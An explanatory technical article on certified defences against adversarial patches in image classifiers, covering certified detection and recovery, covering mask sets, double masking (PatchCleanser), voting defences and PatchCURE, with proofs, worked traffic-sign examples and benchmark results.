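# Certified detection and certified recovery against adversarial patches

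## What is an adversarial patch, and what do the two certificates promise?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, at any position, whose pixels an attacker controls completely. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, and the attacker fills the patch with content that makes this label wrong. The attacker can also print the patch and stick it to an object that a camera will photograph. Defences can offer two kinds of mathematical guarantee for a given clean image. Certified detection proves that every allowed patch causing a wrong label will raise an alert. Certified recovery proves that the defence will return the correct label under every allowed patch.

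*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack with a printed sticker. A standard classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was added to the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, rotations and scales, so an attacker did not need to know the scene in advance. Most earlier attacks had changed pixels across the whole image by amounts too small to notice, whereas this sticker was conspicuous. Brown and colleagues argued that an attack could still succeed, because many systems run without a person checking each image, and a person who noticed the sticker might think it was art.

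*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) considers a patch that makes a classifier label a 50 km/h speed-limit sign as 100 km/h. The sign comes from a German benchmark of traffic-sign photographs. A car that acted on the wrong label would speed up.

Cars on sale today are harder to fool than this example suggests. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on STOP signs and 25 mph signs against four commercial vehicle models. Some attacks disabled a particular function every time, but 28 of the 30 combinations tested had no effect. One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work throughout the approach. The attackers were also weak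 by the standards of the certification literature, because they had no access to the cars' software and built their stickers on publicly available models, hoping they would also work on the cars.

### The attacker that the proofs assume

The certificates assume a much stronger attacker, who knows the classifier and the defence in full. The attacker can place one square, up to a fixed size, anywhere on the image and give its pixels any values, but cannot change any pixel outside the square.

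In symbols, let x be the clean image, z any image of the same size, and P a grid of zeros and ones with ones exactly where the patch lies. Let 𝒫 be the set of all permitted patch regions. The set of patched versions of x is then

A(x) = { (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z : P ∈ 𝒫, z any image },

where ⊙ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The first term keeps x outside the patch and the second pastes z inside it. Choosing z = x changes nothing, so the clean image itself belongs to A(x).

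The set of images the attacker can produce is enormous. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels fills about 2% of such an image and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. At each position, the attacker can set all 1,024 pixels freely. Nobody can test all of these images, so a proof has to cover them without checking each one.

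The defender must know an upper limit on the patch size. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) points out that a certificate against a square also holds for any patch that fits inside it. The certificate does not cover a larger patch. The limit applies to the patch's size in the image, and a sticker on a speed-limit sign fills more of the image as the car gets closer.

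### Why researchers turned to proofs

Early defences looked for telltale features of a patch, and an attacker who knew those features could get around the defences. Chiang and colleagues tested two such defences on ImageNet. Local Gradient Smoothing dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and Digital Watermarking blanks out areas to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. Against a 42 × 42 patch from an attacker who ignored the defence, accuracy stayed at 78% with the smoothing and 56% with the watermarking. When the attacker designed the patch with the defence in mind, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, even though the attacker could use only the corners of the image. Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified recovery defence, which computes, layer by layer, the range of values that any patch could produce inside the network. The concurrent *Minority Reports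 Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified detection defence, which classifies many partly covered copies of the image and checks whether the predictions disagree.

### The two guarantees

A detector produces two things for an image x: a label f(x) and a decision w(x) on whether to raise an alert. Let y be the true label. The clean image x has certified detection if

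for every x′ in A(x): f(x′) ≠ y implies w(x′) = alert.

A recovery defence produces a label g(x). It works this label out from an ordinary image classifier, the base classifier, but g(x) need not be the label that the base classifier gives to the whole image. The clean image x has certified recovery if

for every x′ in A(x): g(x′) = y.

If a clean photograph of the 50 km/h sign has certified detection, no sticker within the size limit can make the system report 100 km/h, or any other wrong sign, without an alert. If the photograph has certified recovery, the system reports 50 km/h whatever such a sticker looks like and wherever it sits.

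| Situation, for a certified image | Certified detection | Certified recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A patch makes the base classifier's label wrong | An alert, but no usable label | The correct label, but no warning of the attack |
| A patch is present and the base classifier's label stays correct | No promise either way about an alert | The correct label |
| There is no patch | No promise of silence, unless the definition adds one | The correct label |

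In the first row, a detector warns that something may be wrong with the sign but doesn't provide the speed limit, while a recovery defence provides the correct speed limit without warning that someone has tampered with the sign. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes both gaps and aims to close them with a single defence.

Papers define certified detection differently. *CrossCert* requires an alert when the patch changes the label that the clean image received (f(x′) ≠ f(x)). The 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues requires one whenever the label is wrong, which is the version given above. The two conditions are the same for a correctly classified image but differ for a misclassified one. Suppose the classifier mistakes a clean image of a cliff warning for a no-limit sign, and the detector raises an alert. An attacker can then use the patch to suppress the alert without changing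 the wrong label, and *CrossCert*'s definition permits this. Under the stricter 2025 definition, a misclassified image can be certified only if the detector raises an alert on it without a patch, because x belongs to A(x).

Definitions also differ on whether a certified clean image must pass without an alert. McCoyd and colleagues count an image towards their certified accuracy only if it does. The 2025 definition does not require this, so on its own it would certify every image for a useless detector that always raises an alert.

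### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that the defence classifies correctly and that carry the certificate in question, so detection and recovery each have their own figure. To compute either, a researcher checks whether each clean test image meets a condition that, by a theorem, guarantees that the certificate's promise holds for all of A(x). The check doesn't require running an attack, but it does require the true label to determine whether the classifier's answers are correct.

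On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, McCoyd and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.4% for one setting of their detector, counting any alert as an error. Its certified accuracy for detection against 5 × 5 patches is 43.8%. The difference is the 48.6% of images that the detector handles correctly without an attack but can't certify against these patches.

Those images are not necessarily vulnerable, and McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of their uncertified images were safe. The accuracy a defence would keep against the best possible attacker is generally impossible to compute exactly, but we can bound it from both sides. (For detection, an alert on an attacked image counts as a success.) Running any attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might do more damage. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, because the proof assumes the worst about everything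 the patch could influence, and a real patch may not achieve that.

Later experiments give that suspicion mixed support. Zhou and colleagues used a patch 32 pixels wide to attack images that a basic masking detector could not certify. The attack succeeded without raising an alert on almost all of these images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. On German traffic signs, where the classifier is much more accurate, it succeeded on more than a quarter. So for that detector, the lower bound is probably close to the true value on ImageNet and may be pessimistic on traffic signs, though a stronger attack could still narrow the gap.

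Certified accuracy is measured on a test set and doesn't guarantee the result for any new image. The check starts from a clean, labelled image, but an image in deployment has no label and may already contain a patch. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) explicitly does not aim to guarantee results for individual images in the wild. In deployment, certified accuracy is an estimate, which is good only if the images resemble the test set. Certifying incoming images requires a different construction, which *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attempts.

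### Covering mask sets

Most of the defences rely on masks, which are blocks of pixels that the defence blanks out before classifying the image. If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacked image and the clean image are identical once masked, so the base classifier must give both the same label, and the attacker cannot influence that label. Certified detectors apply this fact to one mask at a time, and the main recovery method applies it to pairs of masks.

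The defender does not know where the patch is, so one mask is not enough. A covering mask set contains, for every allowed patch position, at least one mask that fully hides the patch. Sliding a patch-sized mask across the image one pixel at a time would produce such a set, but the classifier has to run once for each mask. Xiang and colleagues move the mask in larger steps and enlarge it so that the set still covers every allowed position.

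Consider a single row of pixels, a patch of p pixels and masks that start s pixels apart. The mask side must then be at least

m = p + s − 1.

If one mask starts at pixel a and the next starts at a + s, the first mask has to hide every patch that starts at pixels a through a + s − 1, because the second mask misses the first pixel of each of these patches. The last of them ends at a + s + p − 2, and a mask from a to that pixel is p + s − 1 pixels long. The defender places the final mask flush with the far edge of the row, even if that makes the last step shorter than s.

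A strip of six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, is small enough to check by hand. With a patch of two pixels and a step of two, the masks must be three pixels long. They start at positions 0, 2 and 3, and so they hide pixels 0–2, 2–4 and 3–5. A two-pixel patch has five possible positions:

- The first mask hides a patch on pixels 0–1 or 1–2.
- The second mask hides a patch on pixels 2–3 or 3–4.
- The third mask hides a patch on pixels 4–5 (and also one on 3–4).

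Three masks therefore do the work of the five that a step of one pixel would require.

In two dimensions, the defender applies the same rule to each axis and combines the positions. Xiang and colleagues first choose k, the number of mask positions per axis, to fit the available compute, then calculate the step from it. For an image of side n, the step is (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, this gives 193/6, which rounds up to 33, and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 on each axis, with a shorter last step so that the final mask ends at the image edge. Each of the 36 resulting masks hides 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels, which is about 8% of the image and four times the area of the patch.

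The same arithmetic with other budgets shows what the defender trades away:

| Masks per axis | Total masks | Mask side (pixels) | Share of the image hidden by each mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 33% |
| 3 | 9 | 96 | 18% |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 13% |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 8% |
| 193 | 37,249 | 32 | 2% |

A mask over a third of the picture may well hide the object, and the classifier then gets the label wrong even without an attacker. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 ImageNet images, varying the number of masks from 4 to 36. With 4 masks, their defence took 79 milliseconds per image and had a certified accuracy for recovery of 44.3%. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds and reached 62.2%.

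The covering property also lets a defender handle patches that aren't square. Xiang and colleagues built masks for six rectangles, chosen so that any rectangle of up to 1% of the image fits inside at least one of them, from long thin strips to near-squares. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy for recovery was 49.8% against these patches, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

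## How does a certified detector guarantee an alert?

A basic masking detector classifies the unmasked image, then a copy of it under each mask. It raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. With the 36 masks worked out above for ImageNet, the base classifier runs 37 times per image.

For a mask M, written as a grid with ones where the mask lies, the masked copy of x is x_M = (1 − M) ⊙ x. The detection rule is then

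w(x) = alert if f(x_M) ≠ f(x) for at least one mask M in the covering mask set.

The detector applies this rule to every incoming image, without using the true label. The check for a certificate is separate and does use the true label, y. A clean image x has certified detection if

f(x_M) = y for every mask M in the covering mask set.

This is one-mask agreement (every masked copy receives the same label) with the added requirement that the shared label is the true one.

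### The proof

Suppose a clean image x passes the check. An attacker fills the region P with content from an image z, producing the attacked image x′, and the attack succeeds, so f(x′) ≠ y. The alert follows in four steps, which Zhou and colleagues set out formally in their 2025 paper.

1. The mask set is covering, so it contains at least one mask that hides all of P. Call this mask H.
2. Applying H to the attacked image blanks out every pixel that the attacker changed. In symbols, x′_H = (1 − H) ⊙ [(1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z] = (1 − H) ⊙ x = x_H. The term with z vanishes because 1 − H is zero wherever P is one.
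3. The base classifier gives identical images identical labels, so f(x′_H) = f(x_H) = y.
4. The whole attacked image has a label other than y, and the copy under H has the label y. The two labels conflict, so the detector raises an alert.

The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, and it holds even if the attacker controls the label of every other masked copy. Knowing the masks in advance doesn't help the attacker, because the mask H covers everything placed inside P.

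The detector raises no alert on a clean image if the base classifier correctly labels the whole image and every masked copy, because all the labels then agree.

### A speed-limit sign with three masks

Each pixel in the six-pixel strip from the previous section now represents one column of a photograph of a 50 km/h sign. The patch is two columns wide. The left mask hides columns 0–2, the middle mask hides columns 2–4 and the right mask hides columns 3–5. The table gives the labels, in km/h, for one sign with a certificate and one without.

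| Image | Whole image | Left mask | Middle mask | Right mask | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sign, clean | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Certified sign, patch on columns 0–1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Uncertified sign, clean | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| Uncertified sign, patch on columns 4–5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | No |

In the best possible attack on the certified sign, the patch changes the label of the whole image and of both copies in which it remains visible. The left mask covers the patch in the other copy, so that copy keeps its label of 50, which triggers the alert.

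The base classifier also labels the uncertified sign correctly when it sees the whole image. But the right-hand mask hides whatever distinguishes this sign from a 100 km/h sign, so the classifier labels that masked copy as 100. Because the labels disagree, the detector raises an alert on the untouched sign. The attacker places the patch where the right-hand mask covers it and designs it to change the other three labels to 100 as well. All four labels then agree on the wrong speed, so the detector raises no alert.

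An attack can avoid an alert only if every mask that hides the patch already produces the same wrong label on the clean image. Both the middle and the right mask would hide a patch on columns 3–4, for example, so the copy under the middle mask would keep its label of 50 and trigger an alert. In this strip, each mask is the only one that hides some patch position, so one wrong label is enough to leave a position where an attack could avoid an alert.

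Zhou and colleagues found such a sign in the German traffic-sign benchmark. The base classifier correctly labelled the whole photograph 50 km/h but labelled some of the masked copies 100 km/h. When a patch was added, all the labels agreed, so the detector raised no alert. They also tested their attack on this detection rule, described in the previous section, with patches up to 96 pixels wide. Across all images, including certified ones, the attack produced a wrong label without an alert on 6.8% to 18.8% of the traffic signs, depending on the patch size, and on more than a quarter of the ImageNet images at every size. HiCert, the detector they propose, reduces these failures by also raising an alert when the base classifier is unsure about a masked copy.

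### Why the alert comes without a correct label

When the patch is on the certified sign, the detector's results include the correct label, which comes from the copy with the left mask. The proof guarantees that at least one masked copy is free of the patch, but the labels don't show which one.

The labels 100, 50, 100 and 100 could also come from an untouched 100 km/h sign, because the left mask might hide the digit 1 and cause the base classifier to output 50. The correct label is 50 for the attacked sign and 100 for the untouched one. A program given only these four labels must return the same answer for both signs, so it will be wrong about one of them.

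McCoyd and colleagues show the same ambiguity on a handwritten digit. The base classifier labelled most masked copies as 3 and a cluster of them as 5. A patch in the upper left of a genuine 5 could have caused this pattern, but the image was clean and the 5 labels were ordinary classification errors.

A detector can still guess the patch's location from where the disagreement occurs. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues) describes a detector that reports a possible patch location with its alert. On 10,000 ImageNet images that the base classifier normally labels correctly, adding patches that covered 5% of the image reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. Blanking out the suspected locations raised it to 85.8%. These results cover only the patches tested, and a different attacker might do more damage.

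An attacker who only wants to stop the system from producing a label may settle for triggering the alert. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues call detection a weaker notion of robustness than recovery.

### Wrong labels and changed labels

The proof above guarantees an alert on every wrong label. *Minority Reports*, *ScaleCert* and *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) aim for this guarantee. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) and *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) use the other definition described earlier, which requires an alert on every change of label.

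The detection rule can stay the same under both definitions, but the certificate differs. For a guarantee against changed labels, every masked copy of the clean image must receive the label that the whole image received, whether or not that label is correct:

f(x_M) = f(x) for every mask M in the covering mask set.

Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee by supposing that a patched version x′ of such an image raises no alert. All masked copies of x′ then have the label f(x′). One of those copies hides the patch, so it is identical to a masked copy of the clean image x, which has the label f(x). Therefore f(x′) = f(x), and the patch has not changed the label. Li and colleagues call an undetected attack of this kind "harmless".

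Like the definitions, the two certificates coincide when f(x) = y, so the choice between them doesn't affect certified accuracy for detection. They differ on images that the base classifier gets wrong without any patch:

| Labels of the masked copies | Alert on the clean image | Certificate against wrong labels | Certificate against changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repeat the wrong label of the whole image | No | No | Yes |
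| All have the true label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any other combination | Yes | No | No |

Zhou and colleagues counted how often the second row occurs. Their main base classifier mislabelled 8,751 of the 50,000 ImageNet images in the test. Across patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide, it labelled every masked copy correctly for only one of those images. There were none with the 32-pixel patch, so the exception presumably came from one of the larger sizes. Such cases are unsurprisingly rare, because the classifier must mislabel the original image but label it correctly whichever region is hidden.

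The first row is far more common. With the 32-pixel patch, the detector raised no alert on 37.9% of the misclassified images, or about 3,300, because every masked copy received the same wrong label. Each of these images qualifies for a certificate against changed labels, even though the system would act on a wrong label.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the patch-free copy may have the wrong label. They attribute such errors to the base classifier, not the attacker, and argue that a developer can estimate how often they happen from clean data if the images in deployment are similar. Zhou and colleagues object that this definition underestimates an attacker who knows the true label and can benefit from keeping the wrong one in place.

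For the first row, Huang and colleagues are right that a patch gains the attacker nothing, since the system already mislabels the clean image without an alert. But a car that misreads a sign is in danger whatever the cause, so a guarantee against wrong labels is more useful for a system that acts on its labels. The objection is stronger for the image in the third row, which neither certificate covers. The detector warns about the clean image, but an attacker may be able to remove the warning and keep the wrong label, as with the cliff sign described earlier.

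McCoyd and colleagues call an image "certified safe" if every patch must either leave the label unchanged or raise an alert, and "certified accurate" if the label is also correct.

### From *Minority Reports* to *ViP*

All five detectors compare masked copies, but they differ in what counts as a disagreement and in what they return after an alert.

| Detector | What triggers an alert | Guarantee for a certified image | Output on an alert |
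|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports, McCoyd and colleagues | Two labels each win a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring mask positions | Alert on every wrong label | No label |
| PatchGuard++, Xiang and Mittal | A masked copy confidently contradicts the whole image | Alert on every wrong label | No label |
| ScaleCert, Han and colleagues | A cluster or majority of the masked copies contradicts the whole image | Alert on every wrong label, but not deterministic | A possible patch location in the main case |
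| PatchCensor, Huang and colleagues | Any masked copy contradicts the whole image | Alert on every change of label | The label, marked as unverified |
| ViP, Li and colleagues | The masked copies disagree with one another | Alert on every change of label | A warning in place of the label |

Minority Reports groups neighbouring mask positions into blocks of nine, which makes the detector less sensitive to stray errors. The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so all nine positions in some block hide the patch completely. In the simplest version, a block votes for a label only if all nine masked copies of the image get that label, so a single misclassified copy can't cause an alert. The certificate requires every block to vote for the true label. McCoyd and colleagues note that if a block doesn't vote, a patch in that area could go undetected.

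Han and colleagues state the usual kind of theorem for ScaleCert, that a certified image gets either the correct label or an alert, but they allow for "rare examples that violate our assumption". Zhou and colleagues classify the guarantee as not deterministic. A plausible reason is that ScaleCert masks only the regions that feed the most strongly activated neurons in an early layer of the network. A patch can change which neurons those are, whereas the basic proof relies on a fixed set of masks that the attacker can't influence.

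Much of the development after Minority Reports aimed to reduce computation. McCoyd and colleagues moved a 7 × 7 mask one pixel at a time across a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 masked copies. The same approach on an ImageNet image takes 36,481 runs of the classifier, and Han and colleagues reported a time of about 49 seconds per image. Their method needs fewer than 100 masks.

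Xiang and Mittal reduced the computation by masking the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Their classifier computes each feature from a window of 33 × 33 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. The network extracts the features once, and the detector then masks one block after another. On CIFAR-10, this defence needed about one-hundredth of the computation that Minority Reports did. However, the small windows prevent the classifier from making full use of the overall scene.

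PatchCensor and ViP avoid that restriction by using vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and let every tile exchange information with the others. To mask a region, the defence excludes its tiles from the computation. Huang and colleagues could do this with an existing network, without retraining it. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel tiles, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 3 × 3 tiles. A 3 × 3 mask has 12 × 12 = 144 positions on the grid, which together cover every possible patch position.

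Li and colleagues also extended the guarantee to two patches at once. The proof requires only a mask that hides everything the attacker changed, so one mask must be able to cover both patches, however far apart they are. The method treats opposite edges of the image as joined, so a mask that runs off one side continues on the other. On the 14 × 14 grid of tiles, some position of a 10 × 10-tile mask will then always hide two 32-pixel patches. Each mask removes 100 of the 196 tiles, so the base classifier has to find the true label from less than half of the image at each of the 196 mask positions.

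## How does double masking return the correct label?

At least one masked copy of an attacked image is free of the patch, but a detector's labels don't show which one. *PatchCleanser*, the recovery defence by Xiang and colleagues, tests the copies by masking them a second time. If the first mask already hides the patch, a second mask only removes more of a clean image, and the label should stay the same. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the wrong label should change to the correct one.

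Xiang and colleagues call this algorithm double masking. It classifies the image under each mask in a covering mask set and then leaves by one of three exits:

1. If all the copies get the same label, the algorithm returns that label.
2. If they don't, the algorithm finds the most common label and examines each mask that produced a different one. It keeps this dissenting mask in place, adds every mask in the set in turn, and classifies the resulting copies. If they all get the same label, the algorithm returns it.
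3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, the algorithm returns the most common label from the first round.

The second round also pairs the dissenting mask with itself, which hides no additional pixels. If the second-round predictions are unanimous, they therefore match the label predicted with that mask in the first round. The algorithm never classifies the unmasked image, and it always returns a label and never raises an alert.

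### Why no exit can return a wrong label

The proof needs a stronger condition than the one for detection. Let x_MN be the clean image x with the masks M and N both applied. The image has two-mask correctness if

f(x_MN) = y for all masks M and N in the covering mask set,

including the cases where M and N are the same mask. Two-mask correctness therefore includes the condition that every copy with a single mask gets the true label.

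Now suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and let H be a mask that hides the whole patch. Any copy of the attacked image that includes H, with or without another mask, is identical to the same copy of the clean image. It therefore has the label y. This fact rules out a wrong label at each exit:

1. If the first round is unanimous, the shared label is y, because the copy under H has that label.
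2. If a dissenting mask D has a unanimous second round, the shared label is again y, because one of the copies has both D and H applied.
3. Suppose the algorithm reaches the last exit and the most common label is wrong. Then H is a dissenting mask, since its label is y. Every copy in its second round includes H and has the label y, so the algorithm would already have returned y. This is a contradiction, so the most common label must be y.

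The proof holds even if the correct label is rare in the first round. An attacker who controls 35 of the 36 first-round labels can make them all wrong, but the remaining mask will still give the correct label, which will differ from the others and pass its second round.

As with detection, an image that fails the check may still be safe. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.6% for recovery. They then attacked the images with patches designed against the undefended classifier. The defence's accuracy was 77.2% against a patch at one random position, refined over 100 steps. With 200 steps and ten positions, accuracy fell to 69.9%. A patch designed against double masking might reduce accuracy further.

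### The speed-limit sign with a second round

This example uses a photograph of a 50 km/h sign and a covering set of three masks, A, B and C. The photograph must be wider than the earlier six-column strip, which the left and right masks together would blank out completely. The attacker places the patch where only mask A hides it and tries to make the classifier label the sign 100 km/h.

| Situation | Label under A | Label under B | Label under C | Second round | Label returned |
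|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 50 | 50 | 50 | None | 50 |
| The patch changes the labels under B and C | 50 | 100 | 100 | Under A: all copies 50 | 50 |
| The patch changes the label under B only | 50 | 100 | 50 | Under B: 50 when A is added, otherwise 100 | 50 |
| The patch changes the labels under B and C, and A and C together hide the digit | 50 | 100 | 100 | Under A: 100 when C is added, otherwise 50 | 100 |

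In the second row, two of the three labels are wrong, but mask A gives the minority label and its second-round labels all agree, so the algorithm returns 50. In the third row, mask B gives the minority label, which is wrong. Adding A hides the patch and restores the label 50, so B's second-round labels don't all agree. The algorithm therefore discards B and returns the most common label.

The last row has the same sign as the second row, except that masks A and C together hide the digit that distinguishes 50 from 100. The classifier predicts 100 for that copy. The patch isn't visible in the copy, so the attacker has no influence over this mistake. But the second round under A is no longer unanimous, so the algorithm discards A, finds no other dissenting mask and returns 100.

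A detector would still have raised an alert on this sign, because the label under A differs from the label of the whole image. The classifier labeled all three single-mask copies of the clean sign correctly, so the sign has certified detection but not certified recovery.

Double masking can also return a wrong label when there is no patch. Suppose mask B alone hides the digit on a clean sign, and the classifier labels that copy 80. Adding A or C doesn't uncover the digit, so the second round under B may well be unanimous. The algorithm then returns 80, even though the label was 50 under both A and C. Such errors are uncommon on ImageNet, where double masking reduced the clean accuracy of a vision transformer from 84.8% to 83.9%.

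### When a mask hides the evidence

Traffic signs are a difficult case because a small symbol in the centre often determines the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied double masking to 2,000 images from the German benchmark, using 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4% of the image (*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, 2026). With normally trained classifiers, certified recovery accuracy was only 1.7% for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50, a larger standard network.

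For the small network, a single mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test images received a certificate. Many of these signs would probably fail the check for certified detection too, since one mask is often enough to hide the digits.

Saxena and colleagues designed a patch for each image to attack the undefended ResNet-50, and these patches reduced the model's accuracy to 76.6%. Adding double masking reduced it further, to 74.6%, because the classifier made so many mistakes on the masked copies.

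They then retrained both networks on images with two masks from the defence's own set, choosing central masks more often than the others. Certified accuracy for recovery rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. The defended ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose to 85.7%, but its clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The guarantee still holds after this retraining because the proof does not depend on how the base classifier works.

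Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once per setting, so the exact gains are uncertain. The accuracy figures also don't show what the retrained networks use when the digits are missing. They may recognise the parts of the digits that remain visible, or they may rely on the background, which would be less dependable on other roads.

Xiang and colleagues had already found that training on partly hidden images helps. For their main results, they blanked out two squares of 128 × 128 pixels at random positions in each 224 × 224 training image. The effect was largest on photographed house-number digits, where a ResNet's certified accuracy for recovery rose from 0.9% to 65.3% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. On ImageNet, against a 2% patch, the same training raised it from 41.6% to 53.0% for the ResNet, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% for the vision transformer. Xiang and colleagues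 believe the transformer was more accurate because such networks tolerate missing pixels well.

Certified accuracy also varied widely between classes. On ImageNet, double masking certified every test image of hamsters but only 4% of those of screens. Certified accuracy was generally higher for large objects, since a mask may completely cover a small one.

### The cost of the second round

With 36 masks, double masking runs the base classifier 36 times in the first round and, if the predictions disagree, 36 more times for each dissenting mask it examines. There can be at most 35 dissenting masks, so the worst case is 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 runs. Many of these runs repeat a pair of masks in the opposite order, so a program that stores its results needs at most 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 runs, as Saxena and colleagues point out. Either way, the worst case grows with the square of the number of masks, which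 an attacker could exploit to slow the system down.

Clean images rarely come close to this limit. In the ImageNet experiment that varied the number of masks, the defence with 36 masks averaged 672 milliseconds per image on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds on the same type of card. The defence therefore took about as long as 40 ordinary runs, which suggests that most images needed only the first round. Newer hardware would reduce these times, and several cards could classify the masked copies in parallel.

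Using fewer masks saves time but makes each mask larger:

| Number of masks | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy for recovery, 2% patch | Largest share of the image that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79 ms | 82.7% | 44.3% | 63% |
| 36 | 672 ms | 83.8% | 62.2% | 16% |

Clean accuracy differs by only about one percentage point, but certified accuracy differs by almost 18. On a clean image, the defence can still return the correct label even if the classifier makes a few mistakes. An image is certified only if the classifier is right for every pair of masks, including the pair that hides the most important parts of the image. With four masks, two in opposite corners can hide nearly two-thirds of the image.

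Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster variant called challenger masking. After the same first round, it picks one mask at random as the candidate and a mask with a different label as the challenger. The classifier then labels a copy of the image with both masks applied. If this label matches the challenger's, the method discards the candidate and makes the challenger the new candidate. Otherwise, it discards the challenger. It repeats this until all the remaining masks have the same label.

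Two-mask correctness also guarantees that this variant returns the correct label. The classifier outputs y for any pair of masks that includes H, the mask that hides the patch. So H beats every mask with a different label, whether H is the candidate or the challenger. Each contest eliminates one mask, so the variant needs at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. It certifies the same images as double masking.

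The saving comes with slightly lower clean accuracy, because a wrong label on a clean image can win a contest through a single two-mask copy, while double masking requires a whole round of predictions to agree. Xiang and colleagues kept double masking as their main method because they preferred the higher accuracy.

Checking for a certificate takes the same amount of computation for both algorithms, because it must cover all 666 distinct pairs of masks, but it doesn't delay the system in use.

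### Voting over small pieces

An older recovery method runs the classifier on one small piece of the image at a time. Each piece produces a vote for one label, and the defence returns the label with the most votes. The patch can affect only the votes from the pieces it touches.

Let Δ be the largest number of pieces that a patch can touch. In the worst case, all Δ pieces voted for the correct label on the clean image, and the patch moves all their votes to the strongest rival. The correct label loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the gap between them shrinks by 2Δ. If v(c) is the number of votes for label c on the clean image, the image has certified recovery if

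v(y) − v(c) > 2Δ for every wrong label c.

For example, suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and each piece is a vertical strip 16 pixels wide. One strip starts at each pixel column, and strips that run off the right edge continue on the left, so there are 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 16 − 1 = 47 strips, so the correct label must lead by more than 94 votes. If all the votes go to two labels, the correct label needs at least 160 of the 224.

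Wider strips would show the classifier more of the object, but the patch would touch more of them. If the strips were 64 pixels wide, the patch could touch 95 of them, and the correct label would need at least 208 votes. Defences of this kind therefore use small pieces, which lowers their clean accuracy because a small piece often doesn't contain enough of the object to identify it.

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the main voting defences on ImageNet. De-randomized Smoothing (Levine and Feizi, 2020) had a clean accuracy of 44.4%, while undefended networks reached 80% or more. Its certified recovery accuracy was 14.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Voting defences built on vision transformers came much closer to the clean accuracy of undefended networks. The most accurate of them, ECViT, reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy. But it processed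 only about two images per second, roughly the same speed as PatchCleanser, which had higher clean and certified accuracy. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues still treat the loss of clean accuracy as the main drawback of voting defences.

### PatchCURE and the cost of repeated runs

Double masking is slow because it runs the whole network for every masked copy. PatchCURE avoids much of this repetition by applying the masks partway through the network. The defender splits the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part runs once and turns the image into a grid of features. The defence then masks the features and runs only the second part for each mask, following the same double-masking algorithm.

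In an ordinary vision transformer, every feature can depend on the whole image, so a patch could corrupt all of them before the masks are applied. PatchCURE prevents this by letting tiles exchange information only within small groups in the first part of the model. In one version, each group is a full-height strip two tiles wide, or 32 pixels. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, and so corrupt at most 4 of the 14 columns of features. Masks that cover every possible block of corrupted features then serve as H in the proof.

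Moving the split deeper into the network saves more time, since less of the network has to run repeatedly. But more layers then work under the restriction on sharing information. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet with a transformer of 12 attention layers:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy for recovery, 2% patch | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
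| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
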